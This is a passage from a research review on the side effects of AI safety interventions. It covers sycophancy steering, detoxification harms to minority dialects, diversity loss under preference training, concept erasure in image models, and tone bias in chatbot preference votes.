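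Reducing agreement with users does not reliably make a model refuse more requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a sycophancy direction to three models while fine-tuning them on sycophantic examples, then removed it. The direction is meant to supply the sycophancy during training so that the weights learn less of it.

The method reduced sycophancy, but its effect on responses to harmful requests varied by model and test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of attacks on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, attack success on the first benchmark was 48% before and after, but compliance on the second rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. General knowledge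 and coherence stayed nearly constant throughout, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the larger changes.

### From hostility to sycophancy

Suppressing hostility could plausibly make a model more sycophantic. Hostile texts probably contain more disagreement and less warmth than friendly ones, so subtracting a direction built from these examples could make the model warmer and more agreeable. The warmth experiments suggest that a warmer model would accept more false claims.

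The first half of this route has the weakest support. No experiment described here suppressed hostility and then measured agreement or praise, and in the printed examples some text became more approving while some stayed critical. A model could also become impersonal or evasive instead of warm. It is therefore uncertain whether suppressing hostility would increase or reduce sycophancy, and the error rates of the warmth-trained models are not a sound estimate of the size of the effect.

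Buchan's method could settle the question for a particular model, but which statement in each pair is informative would depend on the concept being suppressed. Suppressing sycophancy risks lowering agreement with true statements, while suppressing hostility risks raising agreement with false ones. Llama already accepted most of the true statements nearly every time, so its responses to them would hardly reveal extra agreeableness. A clearer sign would be if the model began to accept that the Earth is flat, or to accept that films are better than books as readily as that books are better than films.

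## Loss of diversity in what the model writes

You can see flattery or gloom in a single reply, but you can see diversity only across many, so a model can lose much of its diversity while each reply still looks normal. "Diversity" has at least three meanings, and a model can lose one kind while keeping the others.

| Kind of diversity | Example of a loss | Common measure | What the measure misses |
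|---|---|---|---|
| Variety among repeated answers to one prompt | Ten requests for a story idea produce the same idea | Entropy or embedding spread | Which answers have gone |
| Variety across prompts | Stories on unrelated subjects share a heroine's name | Distinct n-grams | The same idea in different words |
| Coverage of groups, dialects and viewpoints | The model handles one dialect much worse than another | Prediction error for each group | Text the model can predict but rarely writes |

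### What the measures capture

An n-gram is a run of n words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word runs in a text divided by the total number of two-word runs. "The old man smiled" and "the old man laughed" together contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.67. *DNAlign* (2026) uses a similar score, based on repeated runs of two to four words, as evidence that its safety method does not constrain the model's language.

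Such scores can miss a severe loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, through its training. On story prompts, a word-variety score for one version rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Over the same training, embedding spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and

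embedding spread = average over all pairs of replies of (1 − cosine similarity)

The model's stories became more similar even as its wording became more varied. Embedding spread can miss disagreement between replies that otherwise closely resemble each other. On contested topics, the same version of the model still contradicted itself across replies, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a range of opinions or incoherence.

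For coverage, researchers usually measure loss, the average of −ln(probability) that the model gives to each actual next token, or perplexity, which is e^loss. A small rise in loss can hide a large omission. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

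−(ln ε) / n

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts that mention female actors. The model then hardly ever writes about them, but its per-token loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046, which looks negligible.

### How much of the loss is entailed

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over different answers:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂ p

Suppose a chatbot has four equally likely answers to a question, one of them insulting. Their entropy is 2 bits. Removing the insult and rescaling the rest leaves three equally likely answers with an entropy of 1.58 bits, so a loss of 0.42 bits is unavoidable. If the remaining answers instead have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is only 0.92 bits, and the further loss of 0.66 bits is off-target. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, which falls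 from 4 to 3 with the unavoidable loss alone and to 1.9 with both losses.

Other baselines besides rescaling are reasonable. If the insulting answer is a rude version of one of the others, a careful suppression would turn it into the polite version. The probabilities would then be 50%, 25% and 25%, which have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The off-target loss would still be 0.58 bits.

Karouzos and colleagues similarly separated out wrong answers, measuring embedding spread among all of a model's answers and then among only the correct ones. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the drop in spread remained among correct answers, so the loss of wrong answers explained little of it. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another. Developers who suppress a harmful concept could likewise compare only the harmless replies of the original and suppressed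 models.

### Minority dialects and identities

The early evidence on coverage comes from two studies of detoxification in 2021. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, adjusting activations with a toxicity classifier, combining the model with a second model trained on non-toxic text, and generating ten replies and keeping the least toxic. They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets.

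Adjusting the activations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English (the researchers' term for the comparison dialect) and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues strengthened the second-model method, that ratio rose to almost 400, and the gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0.

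Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the original and detoxified models. When the prompt was in African American English, they judged the detoxified models worse on relevance to the topic, fluency and style, with the largest drop in relevance.

Welbl and colleagues instead filtered the training data. They removed web documents that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. Filtering raised the loss more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more for African American English than for White-aligned English, widening an existing gap (5.53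 against 4.77 before filtering).

The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, and having less training data may by itself harm rare kinds of text the most. A control model trained on a random 22% of the documents would show how much of the disparity comes from the choice of documents.

That choice is probably partly to blame. Xu and colleagues describe two biases in toxicity data. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many genuinely toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with toxicity, which is another case of the problem of correlated examples. After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

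The classifier also distorted the evaluation. By its scores, tweets in African American English led to toxic text more often after filtering than tweets in White-aligned English (22% against 14%), but human raters gave the two sets of continuations similar toxicity scores (0.02 and 0.04).

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. Filters that removed harmful content also made vulnerable groups more under-represented in the data. Preference training can also introduce this bias. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which predict human ratings, penalise African American English.

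Evidence from current chatbots is harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models underuse the dialect's grammatical features and write stereotyped content about African Americans in extremely positive terms. Training that suppressed open hostility but left the stereotypes in place might produce this combination, but the result does not show what the models wrote before safety training.

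One comparison, however, suggests that safeguards may reduce one kind of unequal treatment. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version on questions in African American English. The uncensored version's explanations scored 11% higher for readability, which the paper interprets as a stronger tendency to simplify for speakers of the dialect. But the 11% figure covers only questions in African American English, and the uncensored version may have given simpler explanations to other users too.

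*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test that could be run before and after suppression. It pairs openings in each of two dialects with continuations in each and measures the perplexity of all four combinations. A model that handles both dialects equally well should assign lower perplexity to the continuation that matches the opening. If suppression reduced this difference only after African American English openings, the model would have become more likely to switch out of the user's dialect.

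### Diversity after detoxification and steering

Newer detoxification studies sometimes report diversity, usually measured by distinct n-grams. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters away from toxicity. Difference-of-means steering noticeably lowered diversity in Falcon and Qwen 2.5, while the paper's own method kept it close to the original in all four models. Detoxification therefore need not make wording more repetitive, though this measure does not capture whether the range of ideas narrowed.

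In *UniDetox* (2025), a safety instruction in the prompt markedly reduced the diversity of the generated text. The instruction had only a limited effect on toxicity in OPT-6.7B and failed to detoxify the other models. Little of the lost diversity can be a necessary result of removing toxic text, because most of the toxicity remained.

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) measured variety across prompts more thoroughly, but steered OLMo 2 models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source. The study used ten steering strengths and 100 prompts per concept, and measured diversity by compressing the whole set of replies, since repetitive text compresses well. Diversity fell as strength rose in seven of eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy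 in the smaller model, where diversity rose with strength (a correlation of +0.73). Variety within single replies fell less consistently.

These correlations measure how steadily diversity changed but not the size of the change. Some of the narrowing from steering towards a concept is unavoidable because it gives every reply something in common, which steering away from the concept does not do. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) found that steering towards better quality or a particular language generally increased diversity, so steering does not always narrow the output.

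### Narrowing under preference training

Chatbots vary their answers less than the pretrained models they come from. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. Among other tests, each model invented 100 customers and their reviews of a coffee machine. The chat model's customers were more alike, and it spread its probability over fewer next tokens. Mohammadi attributed the difference to safety training meant to reduce bias. But Meta had also trained the chat model to follow instructions and to give responses people prefer, so the comparison can't identify which part of the training was responsible.

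Preference training can narrow output whatever its subject. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, the trained model produces the majority's choice far more often than the share of people who prefer it. For two responses, the ideal result of standard preference training is

new odds = original odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

where β is the coefficient that limits how far the model moves. Suppose the original model gives two greetings equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. The preference odds are 60/40 = 1.5. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, so the model uses the first greeting about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would do so 60% of the time. Neither greeting is harmful, and nobody has asked to suppress the second.

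Some models lose diversity on tasks unrelated to harm. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose evenly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. Ordinary training examples can also make a model repeat story elements. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work that traced one open model's recurring stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

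Karouzos and colleagues measured at which stages of training the loss occurs. They took 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and compared how spread out the answers' embeddings were after each stage with the spread for the pretrained model. The "Think" model is trained to reason before answering, and the "Instruct" model is trained to answer directly. The changes are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

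| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think lost most of its diversity before preference training began, probably because its examples came from only two other models. Instruct learned from more sources and kept more diversity until DPO. Versions that skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average but were much less accurate. The alternative to the safety explanation therefore includes both preference training and fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, since either can reduce diversity.

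The size of the loss also varies greatly between models. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions and counted the questions for which all ten answers meant the same thing. This happened for 1.0% of questions with the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with its chat version, but only 5.5% with a small Llama chat model and 0.5% with Tulu 3, which had also gone through preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found models whose output was more varied than the human text they were meant to match.

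*The Price of Format* (2025) found that output was less diverse when prompts included the markers that divide a chat into turns than when they gave plain instructions without them. A comparison that uses those markers only for the chat model will overstate training's effect on diversity.

### Separating safety from general training

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, come closest to comparing safety and diversity directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to follow instructions, then trained copies of it on a mixture of general and safety data with four preference methods: DPO; PPO, a form of reinforcement learning; KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad; and ORPO, which combines preference training with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful requests in one test set, and its average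 embedding spread across four sets of harmless prompts.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Embedding spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 91% | 0.282 |
| ORPO | 46% | 0.289 |
| KTO | 34% | 0.240 |
| DPO | 2% | 0.264 |
| PPO | 2% | 0.279 |

Suppressing harm does not seem to be the main cause of narrowing, because the safest models did not narrow most. PPO lost almost no spread, while KTO, which was much less safe, lost 15%. Janiak and colleagues conclude that every method except ORPO reduced diversity, but PPO's spread was slightly higher than the baseline on two of the four sets. Their combined diversity score, which adds word variety and logical difference, barely differed between methods.

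The choice of method seems to affect diversity more than the amount of harm removed does, though the experiment cannot settle this. Janiak and colleagues write that their setup isolates the effect of adding safety data, but the baseline had neither safety data nor preference training, so two things changed at once.

Training another set of models would separate the effect of suppressing harm from that of preference training in general. They would share the safety models' starting model, method and number of preference pairs, but use harmless pairs in place of the safety pairs. Any narrowing on harmless prompts that appears in both versions comes from preference training, and any extra narrowing in the safety version comes from suppressing harm. Both versions should have the same KL divergence from the starting model, since a model that has moved further may narrow more for that reason alone.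 A third version, trained to avoid a harmless concept such as the weather, would show whether suppressing any concept has the same effect.

Developers already build models matched this closely. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other learned to give as much help as safety allows. Measuring diversity in such a pair would show whether the style of safety training matters, but not the overall effect of safety training, because both models had it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares an aligned model with one that had no safety training, using harmless questions in several languages. However, it measures the usefulness of the answers rather than their diversity, and its definition of safety alignment includes preference training.

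None of the studies described here includes the full comparison, and the review *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes as understudied the question of how to make AI safe without making it uniform. The rival explanation is strongest for repeated answers to one prompt, which become less varied even when the task has nothing to do with harm. It does not explain the 2021 losses for minority dialects and identities, because those models had no preference training and the toxicity data was known to be biased against the same groups.

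## What erasing a concept does to other images

Detoxification did some of its worst damage to harmless text that toxicity classifiers tend to mistake for abuse. Erasing a concept from an image model has a similar pattern, which researchers can test more directly by erasing one object, asking the model for a similar one and checking whether it appears. Most of these experiments erase harmless objects or painting styles from versions of Stable Diffusion, but a few erase nudity, guns or real people.

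### How researchers evaluate an erasure

The usual evaluation, as Kim and Qi describe it, has three parts. A classifier counts how often the erased concept still appears when the prompt asks for it. The CLIP score, which measures how closely each image matches its prompt, shows whether the model still follows other prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the features of many generated images with those of a reference set, and a lower score is better. The prompts for the last two usually come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

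Both of these general scores can hide severe damage to a few subjects. If each image had only one feature, FID would be

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose an erasure ruins 1% of the images, shifting the feature by 10 units in each, and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall mean shifts by 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the first term, compared with 100 if every image had shifted by 10 units.

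In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then prompted it for cameras, which can resemble guns in shape. ESD, which fine-tunes the model, and UCE, which edits its weights in closed form, use only text. Co-Erasing and TICoE, Li and colleagues' own method, also use pictures of the target.

| Method | FID | CLIP score | Recognisable cameras |
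|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 93% |
| UCE | 35.6 | 0.312 | 87% |
| ESD | 31.8 | 0.302 | 68% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.9 | 0.304 | 40% |
| TICoE | 30.9 | 0.304 | 92% |

Co-Erasing lost more than half of the cameras, even though its FID is almost the same as UCE's and its CLIP score is the same as TICoE's. Li and colleagues suggest that a method that learns from pictures can learn the target's shape or pose and then suppress other things that share it.

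Researchers still rely on average scores. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang et al., October 2026) evaluated non-target images with FID and CLIP scores on 30,000 COCO prompts. Those scores can show that a model still works in general, but a developer who erases guns also needs to test whether the model can still generate cameras.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 100 concepts around such neighbours. These include lookalikes (cats and tigers), painters with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader category (goldfish and guppies) and familiar pairs (the sun and the moon). The researchers erased one concept at a time with five methods and generated ten images for each prompt. They used CLIP as a classifier, and the table shows how often it recognised the erased concepts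 and their neighbours. AdvUnlearn and Receler train the model against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 85% | 72% | 69% |
| UCE | 42% | 83% | 21% | 61% |
| ESD | 25% | 66% | 15% | 40% |
| MACE | 16% | 66% | 20% | 49% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9% | 64% | 15% | 27% |
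| Receler | 8% | 65% | 9% | 23% |

UCE seems to spare similar objects, but it also left 42% of the erased ones recognisable. Comparing it with MACE is fairer for artists, where both left about the same share of the target style. UCE still preserved more of the similar styles, so the side effects depend on the method as well as on how thoroughly it erases the concept.

Some neighbours remained recognisable but became distorted, with misaligned body parts or blurring. A model trained on human feedback scored images for freedom from such flaws, and the score fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 after "cat" was erased. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of non-erased concepts and generally preferred the original model's images for quality and lack of distortion. Unrelated concepts, such as a hot air balloon when "cat" was erased, hardly changed.

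Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested closeness more systematically in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They took 79 kinds of object from COCO and described each with every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, any of which could be left out. This gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, such as "a small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 per model. CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures checked what each image contained.

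As measured by CLIP, the original model drew 92% of the concepts that should have survived, while the edited models drew 53% to 67%. Losses were greater for concepts closer to the target. Erasing "red car" also affected red buses, and in one example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the six methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. These losses are off-target effects because a model can draw a red bus without being able to draw a red car.

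The two studies disagree about how far the damage spreads. Saha and colleagues report an average drop of 25 to 39 points across near and distant objects, which is hard to reconcile with the other study's finding that unrelated concepts hardly change. Saha and colleagues' detailed prompts may be easier to disrupt than a request for a balloon.

Some neighbours are also hard to classify. Amara and colleagues paired nudity with the Venus de Milo, a half-naked statue. Losing the statue is an entailed change if the developer wants no nudity of any kind, but an off-target effect if they only want to prevent pornography.

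### Targets that survive under narrower names

Saha and colleagues also erased broad categories, such as "vehicle", and then asked for members of the category, such as "car" or "red car". For seven of the 11 categories, including vehicles, animals and food, every method still produced the category in more than 80% of images. Vehicles appeared in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% for the original model. Narrower concepts could survive too. All the methods still produced a red bird after erasing "bird".

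This is a failure to erase, not an off-target effect, since a developer who erases vehicles presumably wants no cars either. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a similar failure with a harmful concept. After "blood" is erased, a prompt that mentions wounds and stains may still produce bloodstains.

Erasing more of a concept's names is an obvious remedy. Saha and colleagues erased the 63 described versions of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another. This removed couches and teddy bears more reliably than erasing all the versions at once. So many edits could further damage images of chairs, but there is some evidence against this. When Amara and colleagues erased a concept together with its synonyms, similar concepts scored 78 for freedom from distortion, compared with 72 when they erased the concept alone.

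### Attributes that move to other objects

In attribute leakage, an object takes on a property that the prompt gave to something else. Saha and colleagues erased concepts such as "bench" and then used prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". The original model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of images, and the edited models did so in 52% to 61%. Maps of the model's attention suggest how this happens. In the original model, the word "wooden" mainly influenced the region that contained the bench. In the edited model, that influence moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

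The increase is off-target because the model could have removed the bench and drawn an ordinary bird. The most thorough method did not leak the most, although Saha and colleagues describe leakage as the trade-off for effective erasure. RECE left 24% of the targets and leaked in 57% of images, while SPM left 33% and leaked in 61%.

Some of the leakage may come from the words left in the prompt. If "bench" has lost its meaning, "wooden" has no object to describe. Researchers could test this by giving the original model the same prompt with a meaningless word in place of "bench". If just as many birds turned wooden, any method that removes a noun's meaning would probably cause leakage, however well it protected other concepts.

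### Do newer methods preserve neighbours?

Dog breeds are a demanding test because many look alike, and the same is true of flowers. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased single breeds or flowers, then ten at once, and checked whether a classifier still recognised the others. Their method, NLCE, weakens the target concept's direction and reinforces the directions of similar concepts. The original model scored 100% in every test.

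| Method | Neighbours recognised, one concept erased | Targets recognised, ten breeds erased | Neighbours recognised, ten breeds erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 43–59% | 0.4% | 2% |
| UCE | 49–62% | 4% | 10% |
| RECE | 61–73% | 2% | 20% |
| GLoCE | 74–79% | 78% | 78% |
| NLCE | 76–84% | 27% | 92% |

With ten breeds erased, MACE, UCE and RECE also lost most of the other breeds. NLCE preserved far more of them but left over a quarter of the targets recognisable. It preserved more of the other breeds after ten erasures than after one, probably because the version for several concepts applies an edit only when it detects the relevant concept in the prompt. A request for another breed may therefore not trigger any edit.

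The damage to other images also depends on the replacement, which is what the model learns to draw instead of the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues erased ten concepts with the same method, changing only the replacement. Replacements that overlapped with the target did little damage but left more of the target in place. Unrelated replacements removed the target better but did the most damage, both to closely related concepts and to more distant ones. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept from the same category that lacks the target's defining features, such as a different breed of dog in place of a corgi.

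They then combined sibling replacements with a list of similar concepts for the model to preserve. In a test of nine objects with SPEED, a recent closed-form method, CLIP recognised the target in 0.5% of images and its neighbours in 93%. With an empty prompt as the replacement, the figures were 46% and 91%. If some of the tested neighbours were on the list of concepts to preserve, the 93% overstates how often CLIP would recognise unlisted ones.

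When Amara and colleagues added animals such as tigers and panthers to the concepts to preserve while erasing "cat", the tigers improved but the cats gradually came back. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It attributes much of the damage to methods that treat visual structure shared with other concepts as part of the target. Upman and colleagues adjust the target's direction to account for a small set of concepts worth keeping, and report that this preserves other concepts better while remaining competitive at erasing the target.

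Newer methods therefore seem to protect near neighbours better. However, each of these results comes from the paper that proposed the method, and most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and fairly small model.

### Erasing nudity, violence and real people

Nudity is a harder target because nude images also contain people. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether models could still draw people after nudity was erased. The paper used prompts containing the word "person" and counted an image as a success if CLIP matched it to "person" better than to any of 80 unrelated object names.

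| Method | Images matched to "person" | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97% | 14.1 |
| ReCARE (proposed method) | 94% | 13.9 |
| ESD | 89% | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 36% | 15.5 |
| STEREO | 11% | 17.8 |

The two methods that lost most of the people raised FID by only 1.4 and 3.7 points. STEREO's low score partly reflects poor image quality, since the figures in its images were often barely recognisable. AdvUnlearn's score is less certain, because with a different image-recognition model in place of CLIP it was 80%, above the original model's 47%. The paper still describes the ranking of methods as consistent, and the CLIP-based scores correlated at 0.91 with human counts across the three erased concepts.

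*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) includes a similar check. It records how often a prompt for nudity produces an image with no recognisable person, so that a method cannot succeed just by removing people from the image.

Erasing one person can also affect others in the same picture. Shi and colleagues asked for images of two celebrities together after erasing one of them. With Bill Clinton erased, a face classifier recognised the other person in 20% of the images made with RECE and 97% of those made with NLCE.

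None of these studies measured whether erasing nudity or violence changes the sex, skin tone, clothing or mood of the people who remain. Sex is especially worth checking. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested the original Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts, and a detector found exposed female breasts in over 320 images, more than any other exposed body part. When Kim and colleagues searched for words that CLIP associates with nude images, the results included "scarlett", which they discarded as an irrelevant female name. If the examples of nudity mostly show women, erasing it could affect women more than men, as happened with correlated examples in text.

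Suppose a prompt for people on a beach produces 100 images of one person each, 60 of women and 40 of men, and 20 of the women are nude. A careful erasure of nudity would give those 20 women clothes and leave the proportions unchanged. If the model drew empty beaches instead, women would fall from 60% to 50% of the people shown, which would be an off-target effect. To test for this, researchers could generate images from the same prompts before and after erasure, including prompts that never produced nudity, and record the sex, skin tone, clothing and expression of everyone shown.

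Training examples can make the intended change clearer. For nudity, Xiang and colleagues paired 109 nude images with edited versions that show the same person in the same pose and setting, wearing suitable clothes. Clothing is the intended replacement, so a change of identity or pose is a side effect. They also found that NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, often flagged censored or non-explicit images. A developer who chooses the method with the fewest NudeNet detections may therefore remove more than nudity. Toxicity classifiers can similarly encourage bland rewrites.

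These studies also did not measure whether images generated from the same prompt became more alike after erasure. FID depends on both quality and variety, so it cannot isolate a loss of variety. The embedding spread used for text would also work for images. Amara and colleagues already generated ten images per prompt, which is enough to calculate it before and after erasure.

### Comparison with language models

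In both language and image models, general scores don't reflect much of the damage. Reasoning scores barely moved when steering changed a language model's moral judgement, and FID barely moved when people disappeared from an image model's pictures. The side effects also depend on what replaces the target. Subtracting the difference between angry and joyful text adds joy, and redirecting an image model to an unrelated concept damages more of its other pictures. In both kinds of model, intervening only when the target seems to be present can reduce the side effects.

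The image studies mostly tested a capability, namely whether a model could still draw a named object, whereas many of the side effects in language models concern tone or opinion. Finding that erasing cats stops an image model from drawing tigers is therefore little help in predicting whether suppressing insults will make a chatbot flatter its users.

Two of the image results also depend on how these models connect words with pictures. Erasure methods often change the model's response to particular words, which helps explain why it can still draw cars after "vehicle" is erased. A steering direction in a language model acts on the activations regardless of wording, so it may be less prone to this failure, although jailbreaks can still weaken it. Attribute leakage, as in the wooden bird, depends even more on the image model's design, because cross-attention has to match each adjective to a region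 of the picture. The language-model experiments have no direct equivalent.

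## How changes of tone bias human preference comparisons

Developers often test a new chatbot version by asking people which of two replies they prefer. If suppressing hostility also makes the model more cheerful, people may choose its replies because they are cheerful, and the developers may conclude that the model has become safer or more capable. Few studies have measured whether suppression changes tone in this way, but there is much more evidence on how people respond to tone.

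### From votes to scores

In a typical preference comparison, a person sees two models' replies to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such votes on prompts that its users write. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the site's design, explains that so many different voters could hardly apply one grading rubric, so they only choose the better reply. Voters can therefore reward anything they like about a reply, including its tone.

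The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into scores. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The odds that A beats B depend only on the difference in their strengths. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With many models, a logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters never compared directly. Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

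A model's strength includes everything that wins it votes, whether that is accuracy, formatting or charm. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separated out some of this by adding the two replies' differences in length and formatting to the regression. Tone can enter in the same way, as a covariate:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ × (tone of A − tone of B)))

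Here γ is the advantage that one extra point of positive tone gives any model. If γ is 0.3 and A's replies are on average one point more positive than B's, tone accounts for roughly 0.3 of A's lead of 0.41. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, which estimates how often A would win if both models wrote in the same tone.

The regression can estimate γ because each model's cheerfulness varies. If there were only two models and one was always exactly a point more cheerful than the other, we could not tell from the votes whether it won because of its tone or its accuracy.

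Features that occur together cause a similar problem. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. When they considered bold text alone, an increase of one standard deviation raised a reply's estimated odds of winning by 27%. The estimate fell to 19% when they included other formatting, and to 11% when they also included length and language. Cheerful replies may likewise contain more emoji or run longer, so the estimated effect of tone depends on what else is in the regression.

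### Mediators and confounders

Suppose a developer gives the original and suppressed models the same prompts, shows each pair of replies in random order and counts the votes. The models differ only in the suppression, so any consistent difference in tone is a result of it. Tone is then a mediator, a step on a path from the intervention to the outcome. There could be at least two such paths:

suppression → more cheerful tone → more votes

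suppression → fewer insults → more votes

The suppressed model's share of votes measures the combined effect of all the ways suppression affects votes, so it is a fair measure of whether people prefer that model. It becomes misleading when developers treat it as a measure of safety or answer quality, because a change of tone can win votes without improving either. On most everyday prompts the original model would not have insulted anyone, so there are no insults to remove and tone may be the main difference that voters notice.

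Tone can also bias comparisons between different companies' models. Suppose companies that invest heavily in safety also train their models to be friendly, as a separate product decision. Safer models would then win more votes even if nobody cared about safety. Tone is an ordinary confounder here because it affects votes and is correlated with safety but not caused by it.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as its opponent's, by setting the length term of a regression to zero. To test the adjustment, the researchers compared a version of GPT-4 with itself under different instructions. Its win rate against its usual replies was 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was told to be concise. After the adjustment, these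 figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The judge was a language model, so the experiment shows how much style alone can change a win rate, but not how strongly people would react.

Adjusting for tone in a regression can introduce bias, even when the comparison is randomised, because tone can depend on the quality of the reply. A reply that solves the user's problem contains good news, while one that fails to solve it may contain an apology. Positive replies would then win partly because they are better, and the regression would wrongly attribute those wins to tone.

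Counting only pairs of replies with the same tone doesn't solve the problem either, because suppression affects which pairs those are. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes the same mistake in a test of social bias. Researchers often report the share of a model's answers that are stereotyped, leaving out questions it didn't answer. But safety training changed which questions the model answered, so the shares before and after training came from different sets of questions. Similarly, if suppression makes most replies to personal questions cheerful, the pairs that still match in tone will mostly come from technical questions.

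### Arena's sentiment analysis

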